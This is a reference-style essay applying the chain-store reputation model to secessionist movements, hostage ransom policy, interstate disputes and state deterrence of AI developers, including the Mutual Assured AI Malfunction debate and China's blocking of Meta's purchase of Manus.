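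Each additional ethnic group lowered the predicted level of concession by 0.10 on the model's internal scale, which doesn't convert directly into percentages. The standard error was 0.05, which puts the estimate close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Governments also conceded less where the land that other groups might claim had more strategic value, but the land's economic value made no clear difference.

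Sambanis and colleagues doubted the list of movements behind these figures. It contained 148 movements for the years 1955 to 2002, while they found 450. About 55 per cent of the movements on the shorter list had been violent at some point, compared with 30 per cent on theirs, so the shorter list left out many peaceful movements to which governments might have quietly made concessions. From a random sample of 106 movements, they estimated that about 80 per cent of all movements had received at least one concession.

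When they put their own data into Walter's model, the estimated effect of an additional ethnic group shrank from −0.10 to −0.04, and to −0.01 in a stricter version. Neither of the new estimates is distinguishable from zero, given standard errors of 0.04. The effect of strategic land value also disappeared.

This would be a rough test of the chain-store model even with perfect data. The number of ethnic groups in a country includes those that have already made their challenge, but only the entrants still to come matter in the model. A government that fought for twenty years before granting autonomy also gets the same score as one that granted it in the first month. Walter's main estimate depended on a list that missed two thirds of the cases, though her theory may still be right about some governments.

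### Whether the next group holds back

A reputation is worth building only if later groups respond to it. Walter found that governments that had refused one challenger were significantly less likely to face a second or third. In another article, *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006), Walter argued that groups decide whether to challenge a government partly by looking at what it has conceded to others. Political scientists call this the ethnic domino theory, because one group's success is supposed to prompt the next group's challenge. But few groups may dare to challenge a government strong enough to refuse, so the lower rate of later challenges doesn't prove that the refusals deterred anyone.

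Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, found no domino effect. After the Cold War, ethnic groups were no more likely to take up arms when other groups nearby had won territorial concessions. Desirée Nilsson's earlier study of peace settlements in wars with several rebel groups also found no support for the theory.

Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, tried to explain the disagreement. They started from Walter's four conditions for her theory: the government must expect more challengers, the later demands must resemble the earlier ones, other groups must be able to see what the government did, and those groups must be unsure how determined the government is. Bormann and Savun thought researchers had neglected the second condition. Other groups can learn that rebellion works only from a concession to a group that had rebelled, and only groups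 with a grievance of their own would want to copy that group.

They tested this on 723 ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. In the year after one group won autonomy by fighting, another group that had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government was more than 2.5 percentage points more likely to start a territorial civil war, a large increase for something so rare. Groups that already had autonomy or a place in the government did not react.

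The effect was almost gone after ten years, but that partly reflects Bormann and Savun's assumption that a concession's influence halves every three years. They found no increase in civil wars after concessions to peaceful groups, though that estimate is very imprecise and is consistent with a sizeable effect in either direction.

Selten's chain must either fight an entrant or accept it, but a government can fight a movement for years and then grant it autonomy. If Bormann and Savun are right, a government that does this fights a war and still teaches other groups that rebellion works. They give the example of India, where Nehru's government in the 1950s made concessions only to moderates who rejected violence. More groups then demanded autonomy, but none organised an armed revolt. In the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists to weaken moderate rivals in her own party,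 and violent movements spread across the north-east. A Bodo rebel leader said in 1989 that the government negotiated "only with those groups that show their force".

Both leaders faced further challenges, since Nehru's concessions also led to new demands. Whether that counts as a failure of deterrence depends on how much a government objects to peaceful demands. A government that wants to prevent violence may do better to concede early to challengers who follow the rules, although in the chain-store model doing so would end its reputation for fighting.

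The model also assumes that everyone knows who the potential entrants are. Bormann and Savun cite Griffiths, who argued in 2015 that governments worry mainly about challengers that already have their own administrative unit, such as a province with its own officials. A government with fifty minorities but only three such provinces would then behave as if three entrants were waiting.

### Hostages and ransoms

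A government that refuses to pay kidnappers is fighting in the model's sense. The kidnappers get nothing, the government may lose a citizen, and other kidnappers learn what happened. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces the American policy to a press conference in March 1973. The terrorist group Black September had taken two American diplomats hostage in Sudan and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert F. Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard this on the news and murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official a few hours later. Refusal became the general rule, although nobody had compared it with the alternatives.

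Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler pointed out in 1988 that such a pledge has much the same flaw as "fight any entry". Once kidnappers hold someone whose death would hurt the government more than a concession would, the government does better by conceding. The pledge reliably prevents kidnappings only if the kidnappers are sure that the government will keep it whoever they take, and they want nothing except the concession.

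The United States did not always keep its pledge. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran so that Iran would help free Americans held in Lebanon. As hostages came home, the kidnappers took others, which gave them more people to trade. In other cases, foreign governments or private companies paid for Americans. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared countries that refuse with countries that reportedly pay. Jenkins gives these figures from their study for the share of cases in which the kidnappers obtained a concession:

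| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Until 2000, people who kidnapped Americans got something in return more often than people who kidnapped citizens of countries known for paying ransoms. Even the later success rate for kidnapping Americans may be too high to discourage anyone. If a ransom is worth ten times what kidnappers lose when they get nothing, they gain on average from any kidnapping with more than a 9 per cent chance of success.

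Brandt and colleagues modelled kidnappings over time in each group of countries, allowing the underlying rate to jump from one level to another. They found that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013.

Jenkins found little support for deterrence in the total number of kidnappings. Between 1970 and 2016, terrorists kidnapped 356 Americans. In the same database, Britons were the targets in 149 cases, French citizens in 143 and Germans in 108. The United States and Britain, the two countries with the clearest policy of refusal, therefore had the highest totals. Researchers at the think tank New America studied 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016 and also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number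 of its citizens taken.

These findings are compatible with those of Brandt and colleagues. A total number of hostages doesn't show how many Americans were living or travelling where kidnappers could reach them, or how many more would have been seized if Washington had paid. Jenkins notes that after 2001 al Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Brandt and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of paying by comparing each group of countries with itself at different times, but a single well-organised gang could produce both more ransoms and more kidnappings.

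Jenkins lists several reasons why kidnappers might ignore the American policy. Some have never heard of it. Others don't believe it, and suspect a secret payment whenever a hostage comes home. Many don't care, because they want publicity, a human shield or a concession from some other government. In the model, this last group corresponds to entrants who can't be deterred.

When a government refuses to pay ransoms, the losses fall on the hostages. In a West Point study that Jenkins describes, jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of their other Western hostages. The highest estimate by Brandt and colleagues implies that for every 10 people kidnapped from a country that refuses to pay, about 19 would be kidnapped from an otherwise similar country that pays. At the death rates in the West Point study, between four and five of the 10 would die, compared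 with about two of the 19. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the policy, because jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans, and it leaves out people killed with weapons that ransoms paid for. But it shows that a government can deter kidnappers and still lose more hostages.

Refusal can also lead kidnappers to choose other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas began to kidnap company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government gave way, and kidnappers' demands rose there too. The government released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador after that.

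Kidnappings declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, as they did in Uruguay, which had refused to make concessions. Jenkins thinks they declined mainly because the groups responsible were destroyed, often by brutal methods. He concludes that catching kidnappers does more to prevent kidnapping than any policy on ransoms. In the chain-store game, a government that can catch kidnappers is a strong incumbent, so it doesn't need to bluff.

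### Backing down in disputes between states

James Alt, Randall Calvert and Brian Humes applied the chain-store model to alliances in 1988. Their incumbent is a dominant state whose allies can obey or defy it. The allies don't know how much the dominant state would lose by punishing one of them, so it may punish early defiance to deter the others.

Other political scientists doubted that states get reputations for resolve, meaning the willingness to risk war for what they want. Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to its circumstances rather than its character, so backing down doesn't make a state look weak to its adversaries. Daryl Press studied decisions by Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American leaders during the Cold War. He found that they predicted what an opponent would do from its power and its interests in the dispute, and he found no evidence that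 they relied on whether it had backed down before.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, summarising their 2015 study in the online magazine War on the Rocks, replied that the sceptics' methods made reputation hard to find. In game theory, including Kreps and Wilson's model, past behaviour matters because it changes what others believe about a player's interests. A leader who cites an opponent's strong interests may have inferred them from its past behaviour without saying so.

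The timing also matters. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already taken the past into account, and they talk about the latest news. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Britain's behaviour over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not respond with force. A historian who read only the papers from after the invasion would find no trace of this reasoning. (Britain did fight, so the reputation was real but the prediction was wrong.)

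Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore counted how often states faced new challenges, using a list of 2,332 military incidents from 1816 to 2001. They gave a country a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and assumed that this faded over ten years. They allowed for military strength, distance, alliances and how often the country got into disputes. The differences were large:

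| Countries compared | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not in the past ten years | more than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state it had yielded to | about 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, against not in the past ten years (new territorial challenges only) | more than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in the past ten years, against a victory last year | 50% higher |

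Yielding in other kinds of dispute had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo could not rule out that it had no effect. So onlookers seem to learn from a retreat, but less than the state that won does, and they apply the lesson mainly to similar disputes. In the chain-store model, by contrast, the incumbent gets the full benefit of a fight from every later entrant.

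Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had measured who won earlier disputes, not what other states thought of the winner's resolve. States that are good at winning may face fewer challenges for that reason alone. The objection is fair against the result about victories, but it has less force against the result about yielding, which persisted when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared the same pair of countries at different times.

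Her own evidence concerns American threats. Between 1945 and 2007, the United States always followed through on the threats it made in crises to force another state to change its behaviour, but most of these threats failed after the Cold War. Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein believed the Americans would attack and still refused to give in. Pfundstein Chamberlain thinks such leaders expect the United States to start a war but not to make large sacrifices to win it. Leaders who would rather endure such a war than give in cannot be deterred.

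As with the price wars, the challengers who were most afraid may be missing from her cases because they avoided a crisis. She also studied demands that a state give something up, which may be harder to enforce than warnings not to start something. Her evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that one more intervention would make the next threat succeed, but it doesn't show that potential challengers ignore the record of past interventions.

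Fighting may even damage a reputation. According to the dissertation *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a war can leave a country tired of fighting, and foreign governments that notice this will think it less resolved. In Kreps and Wilson's model, fighting doesn't change whether the incumbent is weak or strong, so each fight can only help its reputation. But a government's first fight can wear down its voters' patience for a second, and its challengers may know this.

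### Leaders, courts and mixed motives

In the model, the chain store has one owner throughout, but a government's leaders change, and the leader who bears the losses from a fight may leave office before it deters anyone. With Selten's payoffs and no known last entrant, fighting is worthwhile if the next market is valued at 40 per cent or more of the present one. A state that values it at 90 per cent will fight. A president who is equally patient but cares only about their own time in office, and has a 40 per cent chance of still being there when the next challenger arrives, values it at 36 per cent (40 per cent of 90 per cent) and gives way.

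Challengers may not distinguish so sharply between leaders. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no statistically significant difference in the effects of a retreat between cases where the leader responsible was still in power and cases where that leader had been replaced. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, which reviews later research, reports growing agreement that reputations attach to both states and leaders. A new leader therefore can't count on challengers to disregard a predecessor's retreat. The state's reputation also outlasts each leader's time in office, so leaders lack a reason to fight just to protect it for their successors.

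Leaders also can't always decide how a fight ends. When the US government sued American Airlines, two courts ruled against it. Other airlines learned what the law allowed, but not how determined the government was. In the Iranian affair, the administration used profits from the weapons sales to fund rebels in Nicaragua, which Congress had expressly forbidden. The resulting scandal publicised the broken pledge on hostages. Officials can also make a policy unclear without breaking it. Some warned the families of hostages in Syria that they could be prosecuted for paying a ransom, while the Justice Department maintained that it would not prosecute them.

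A government may refuse a demand for reasons that have little to do with later challengers. In 1970, Uruguay's government refused to release 150 prisoners in exchange for Dan Mitrione, a kidnapped American official, partly because it feared that the army would overthrow it if it agreed. Kidnappers who knew this could infer that the government was afraid of its generals, but not that it would refuse again once the generals were satisfied. American policy at the time was also less about deterrence than about getting host governments to take responsibility for protecting diplomats. Washington began to emphasise discouraging kidnappers only later, and after that cutting off terrorists' money.

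Such motives make a government's record harder to interpret, but they can also make its threats more believable. Jenkins thought the United States should not abandon its policy just because the evidence of deterrence was weak, since refusing also denies terrorists money and keeps convicted prisoners in jail. A government that values those results loses less by refusing, and may prefer to refuse even when no other kidnapper is watching.

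## What the model asks of a state facing AI developers, and the price

Governments dealing with AI developers also face one challenger after another, and each can see how the government treated the last. In terms of the chain-store model, the state is the incumbent and the developers are the entrants. A developer enters when it does something the state has forbidden or warned against, and stays out when it respects the limit.

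| Entrant | What counts as entry | How the state can fight | What the fight may cost the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company | Breaking a rule or refusing the state's terms | Ban, fine, loss of government contracts | Loss of a useful supplier, defeat in court |
| Foreign company | Selling a product or buying a firm against the state's wishes | Closing the market, blocking the deal | Lost investment, trade retaliation |
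| Foreign state's project | Building a system that the state sees as a threat | Sabotage | Retaliation, possibly war |
| Open-weight developer | Publishing a model that the state wants kept private | Punishing the developer | Legal and political trouble, while copies stay in use |

(An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it.)

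The incumbent's gain *a* is how much better off the state is when a developer respects the limit than when it breaks the limit unpunished. The developer's gain *b* is what it gets from breaking the limit unpunished. A weak state would rather tolerate one defiant developer than fight it, so it fights only to deter others. Some developers can't be deterred, perhaps because their customers are elsewhere or because another government protects them.

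### The price of always fighting

Suppose that developers keep coming without a known end, that a share γ of them can't be deterred, and that the state has a firm reputation for fighting. It gains *a* from each developer that stays within the limit and loses 1 on each that doesn't, so on average it earns

(1 − γ)*a* − γ

per developer. A state that always yields earns 0. Fighting is therefore worthwhile only if γ is below *a*/(1 + *a*).

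The state also has to pay for its first fight before it has the reputation. If that one fight convinces everybody, it pays for itself when

[β / (1 − β)] × [(1 − γ)*a* − γ] ≥ 1.

This is Milgrom and Roberts's condition on patience in another form, and without undeterrable developers it reduces to the earlier threshold of 1/(1 + *a*). The arithmetic here and in the rest of the section is this reference's own and uses invented payoffs. With *a* = 2, it gives:

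| Share of undeterrable developers (γ) | Average gain if a fight costs 1 | Lowest β at which the first fight pays | Average gain if a fight costs 5 | Lowest β at which the first fight pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.48 | −0.1 | never pays |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.83 | −2.2 | never pays |
| 2/3 | 0 | never pays | −2.7 | never pays |

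When a fight costs 1, a patient state can gain from a reputation for fighting even if more than half of the developers ignore it. Once two thirds ignore it, no amount of patience is enough. When a fight costs 5, that limit falls to 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A state that overestimates how many developers it can deter, or underestimates what a fight will cost, can therefore lose more by fighting than it gains, even if its reputation deters every developer that can be deterred.

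It is optimistic to assume that one fight convinces everybody. If it takes three fights, a state with γ = 0.3 and a cost of 1 needs a β of 0.78 instead of 0.48. If it takes nine, the state needs a β of 0.92.

If the state left the undeterrable developers alone, its payoff per developer would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 when γ = 0.6. But the other developers must understand why it didn't act, and a deterrable developer has a reason to pretend that it can't be deterred. The claim that a developer can't be deterred is most believable when outsiders can check it, for example when the developer has no staff, customers or property within the state's reach.

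A reputation for fighting may also drive away developers the state wants, just as motorists in Ely and Välimäki's model stop visiting even an honest mechanic. The chain store is happy for every competitor to stay away, but most governments want AI companies to invest, hire and sell to them while obeying the rules. Suppose that for every challenger there is one developer whose presence would be worth 2 to the state. If the state's reputation keeps away a quarter of these developers, its average gain at γ = 0.3 falls from 1.1 to 0.6, and the first fight needs a β of 0.63. If it keeps away 55 per cent, the gain falls to zero.

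In practice, the challenger and the welcome developer will often be the same company. A company that obeys a limit by moving its research abroad counts as staying out in the model, but the state has lost the company and may not have prevented the research. For such a company, *a* could be well below 2 or even negative.

### How fast the challengers come

The developers of the most capable AI models overtake one another quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

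Short gaps between challengers make a reputation more valuable because the state can use it sooner. A state that values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's has a β of 0.986 if a new challenger comes every seven weeks. With *a* = 2 and a cost of 1, its first fight is worthwhile for any γ up to 0.66, just under the two-thirds limit. Leaders also have less reason to leave the fight to their successors, since a president with two years left in office could expect about 15 changes of lead in that time.

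However, a change of lead brings a new AI model rather than a new developer, and much of the contest is between a few companies that keep returning. Kreps and Wilson's war of attrition, with one returning entrant, may be a closer fit. In the earlier example of that game, a weak incumbent could expect to gain nothing once the entrant was 32 per cent likely to be impossible to deter, less than half the two-thirds limit for a stream of separate entrants.

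Governments are also slower than developers. During a year-long lawsuit or merger review, the lead would change about seven times, so several developers would have to decide what to do before they knew the outcome. They would be in much the same position as entrants who arrive in a group, which gives a weak incumbent fewer chances to build a reputation for fighting.

### Releases that nobody can undo

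When Selten's chain wins a price war, the rival may close its shop, but a state that punishes an open-weight developer can't recover the copies people have already downloaded. The punishment may still deter the next developer, though stopping a second company from publishing a similar model achieves little once the first is widely available.

One developer that can't be deterred can therefore undo the benefit of deterring all the others. If seven developers can build a certain kind of model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing it whatever the state does, the chance that at least one publishes is 52 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent chance, it is 92 per cent. In Selten's game, by contrast, losing one town leaves the other nineteen as profitable as before.

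Open-weight developers are also close behind the leaders. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months. Kimi K2.6, published by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. The true lag may be longer, since *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show.

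On those figures, a state that persuades a leading company to hold back an ability may have only four to eight months before an open-weight model can match it. If two years of restraint would be worth 2 to the state, four months would be worth 0.33 and eight months 0.67. When *a* is 0.33 and the state loses 1 by fighting, fighting is worthwhile only if fewer than a quarter of developers are undeterrable. When *a* is 0.67, the limit is 40 per cent. A few months can still be valuable if the state uses them to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws that the next models could exploit.

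The state could protect its gain for longer by deterring the open-weight developers too, but many of them are abroad. Epoch AI's table includes open-weight models that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released in 2026. The American government can restrict their business in the United States, but it can't stop them publishing in China. China's government can, so γ may be quite different for two states that face the same developers. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. A limit that only American companies respect therefore gives the American government only a temporary gain.

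### When the last challenger matters most

In Selten's game, every town is worth the same. If AI systems keep improving, a state may care far more about the developers it will face in a few years than about today's. This strengthens the case for fighting early, because rising stakes have the same effect as patience. If the state's gains and costs both grow by 10 per cent from one challenger to the next, a state with a β of 0.9 should act as if its β were 0.99.

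But the developers' stakes also rise. A fine that stops a small company may be a minor expense for one that expects to transform the economy, so punishments have to grow with what developers stand to gain, or γ will increase. Developers may also learn little about whether a state will fight when it has much to lose from a fight in which it had little to lose. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that when a state backed down, other governments applied the lesson mainly to similar disputes. Banning a chatbot does not show that a state would shut down a laboratory on which its armed forces depend.

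A more serious difficulty is that deterrence in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium breaks down over the last few markets, and raising the stakes there doesn't help a weak incumbent. In the earlier example with ten entrants, the last one stayed out half the time after two fights, because an even chance of gaining 2 exactly offset the incumbent's loss from the second fight. If the last market were worth 20 instead, a 5 per cent chance would offset that loss, so in equilibrium the last entrant would stay out only 5 per cent of the time. Real developers probably won't follow such odds, but a weak state can't assume that its threats will be more believable just because it has more to lose.

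People disagree about whether AI development has a last challenger. An article in Lawfare argues that talk of an AI race implies a finish line that doesn't exist. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, think that firms or nations that don't reach advanced AI first could still pull ahead later if they manage the risks better. If they are right, the state always has another challenger to deter.

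Others think the first developer of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could give its government permanent dominance over all other governments. That developer would be the last challenger. Unlike the chain store in the last town, a state that expects to lose its independence if it yields may prefer to fight even with nobody watching. It would then be a strong incumbent and wouldn't need a reputation to make its threat believable.

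### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into unbeatable military strength. The threatened sabotage would start with mild measures and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think such sabotage is possible at present because frontier AI needs huge, visible data centres and most laboratories have poor security.

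"Superintelligence Strategy" mainly seeks to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and build their own successors. Its argument requires that a state prefer sabotaging a rival's decisive project to submitting, and that the rival know this. The state doesn't need to fight early entrants to build a reputation.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims about China and the United States and gives a probability for each. China would have to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 per cent). Given that, it would have to carry out attacks that delayed American development by at least six months (60 per cent). The United States would then have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). The chance that all three hold is about 25 per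 cent. The first two alone give a 42 per cent chance that China would fight, and in the chain-store model an entrant with *b* = 1/2 would enter at those odds. These estimates are one researcher's judgement, and deterrence depends on what the American government believes. But they show that someone can take the threat seriously and still think it will probably fail.

Sabotage may also not hurt enough to deter an entrant. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a country giving up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If being fought is about as bad as staying out, the entrant might as well try.

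Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still be useful against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If the threats were aimed at the riskiest methods, it might choose safer ones. These are real benefits, but they come from slowing or redirecting a rival that has already entered. A state that wants to keep rivals out would have to impose some further loss on them, for example through sanctions, and would probably lose more itself by fighting.

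The state might lose much more by fighting. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the American government announced that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In the chain-store game the loss from a fight is fixed, but here the entrant can increase it by threatening to retaliate. A state that would fight if it stood to lose 1 may be weak if it stood to lose 5 or 50. According to Delaney, China also has a history of issuing "final warnings" that came to little, so Americans might assume that it was bluffing.

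Hendrycks and Khoja answer that much of this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. This is a fair reply to people who blame MAIM for the risk of war. It doesn't make the threat more believable, because a state deciding whether to attack must consider retaliation regardless of where the danger came from.

### Where entry begins

Everyone in Selten's game can tell when a shop has opened. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no such moment, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. They call this salami slicing, a familiar problem with threats. It is especially hard on a weak incumbent, which loses as much by fighting a slice as by fighting a whole entry but gains much less from preventing it. Fighting over a slice makes sense only if other developers recognise the slice as the start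 of something the state won't accept.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that exact limits are unnecessary. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Governments could also explain their limits in regular talks, and if talks failed, the first mild acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far. Delaney similarly notes that no one knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would happen.

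Vague limits can therefore deter, as long as the state can tell when a developer is approaching one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that it can. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a real advance that needed few chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised.

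Mistaken attacks weaken deterrence because they punish developers that stayed within the limit. Suppose a developer with *b* = 1/2 expects a 70 per cent chance of attack if it breaks the limit. It would hold back if obeying kept it safe. But if it also expects a 30 per cent chance of an equally damaging attack when it obeys, breaking the limit adds only 40 percentage points to the risk, so it goes ahead. A state that attacks on weak evidence can become widely feared and still give developers too little reason to obey.

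The state must also detect and stop a dangerous project faster than the rival can complete it in secret, as Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer a critic who thought an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. They say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time for sabotage but not much for diplomacy beforehand. Rolling back an existing system is harder. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might have to delete dangerous systems and return to weaker ones, and they expect it to be difficult to verify that a rival has done so.

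### What onlookers learn from covert sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney object that nobody may know who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it doesn't matter, because developers will avoid a kind of project that tends to get sabotaged, whoever is responsible. This is true of deterrence in general, but an anonymous attack is a poor way for a particular state to earn a reputation. If nobody knows which state attacked, every state that wanted the project stopped benefits, while the attacker alone bears the burden and the risk of discovery, so each would rather leave the attack to another.

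Outsiders may not know that an attack happened. Suppose that developers see a 10 per cent chance that a state sabotages every project of a certain kind, and that half of such projects fail anyway for ordinary reasons. If sabotage always works, one failed project raises their belief from 10 to 18 per cent. Their belief passes 50 per cent, the level that would deter a developer with *b* = 1/2, only after four failures in a row. An open attack that only a committed state would make could convince them at once, but it would also be much more likely to start a war.

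The victim of sabotage will usually know more about it than onlookers do. A great power whose training run has been corrupted may find the malicious code and work out who wrote it, so early sabotage could well send the message Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. But if the victim keeps the attack secret to avoid embarrassment, other developers learn nothing from it. Covert sabotage is therefore better suited to a contest between two governments than to one against a long series of companies and countries. Secrecy does help a weak state in one way, because others can't easily tell when it has decided not to act.

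Sabotage may also become harder each time. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is possible, since each side will strengthen its defences and use up its existing methods. A chain store can cut its prices as easily in the twentieth town as in the first, but a state that exploits a software flaw to ruin one project may find a month later that every other laboratory has fixed it. By the earlier limit on surprises, with *b* = 1/2, a state may need up to three fights to convince developers who initially think it 10 per cent likely to always fight, and up to nine if they think it 0.1 per cent likely. A state with five methods that each work once would have at least two left in the first case and could run out in the second. Developers who knew it had few methods left would have little reason to fear it, however often it had fought.

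In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between capable states. They also doubt that sabotage could do more than delay AI, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers make progress without large data centres. If everyone knew when that would happen, the last date on which sabotage could work would play the role of Selten's twentieth town, and a weak state's threats would start to unravel backward from that date. Uncertainty about the date helps the state. It also helps that MAIM's defenders want it only until agreements that countries can verify replace it.

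Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. Kreps and Wilson's incumbent has a similar problem, since it can build a reputation only if entrants start with some suspicion that it is strong. But it can survive a few early fights while that suspicion grows. If early fights between nuclear powers carry a serious risk of war, the fights that would build a state's reputation may be too dangerous.

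Some researchers would rather make yielding less dangerous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes increasing resilience to prevent conflict over AI. A state that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would gain less from stopping it, so *a* would be smaller and the state would have less reason to fight. Resilience would also protect the state if the next developer turned out to be undeterrable.

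## Three governments that acted against an AI developer while others watched

Governments have used ordinary legal powers against AI developers in full view of the rest of the industry, whereas sabotage between great powers is a threat that both sides hope never to test. China forced Meta to give up a start-up it had bought, the Pentagon tried to shut a supplier out of American defence work, and Italy's privacy authority took ChatGPT offline for a month. Officials seldom admit to punishing one company to frighten others, so claims about their motives come mostly from judges, journalists and analysts.

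### Manus and the road through Singapore

Manus makes AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks, such as booking a trip, with little supervision. The engineers Red Xiao and Ji Yichao launched it in early 2025 under a Chinese parent company. That May the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million, according to AsiaOne, and the US Treasury soon asked questions about the investment. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) recounts that Manus moved to Singapore almost immediately afterwards. It closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff there. Other Chinese founders had made the same move to get American money and foreign customers, and people in the business call it "Singapore-washing".

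On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus. The companies did not disclose the price, but Reuters put it at about $2 billion, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The Chinese government took four months to respond in full, in steps that Chong describes in *China's blocking of Manus-Meta deal might not send the message it intended*. The commerce ministry began investigating whether the sale broke the laws on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment. On 1 March new rules gave officials more control over technology contracts, and later that month the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing had barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited foreign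 investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal.

Either Manus's move to Singapore or its sale to an American company less than six months later could have been the challenge to Beijing. Semafor reports that Manus had secured Beijing's approval for the move, which suggests that officials objected to the sale. Because they had that approval, Manus's founders may have believed they were already beyond China's reach.

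Chinese state media seemed to be addressing other companies as well as Manus. The day after the order, the state broadcaster CCTV said that China was prohibiting "washing-style" overseas expansion, according to The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups*. Manus was only one of the companies that had expanded this way. In an editorial the same day, *Global Times* hoped that more technology companies would find their place in China. Analysts told The Straits Times that Beijing was making an example of Manus, and the columnist at AsiaOne called the order a "deterrence effort" that local entrepreneurs would notice. But officials described an ordinary review under the law, and industry analysts cited by *Global Times* said the approach targeted no particular company.

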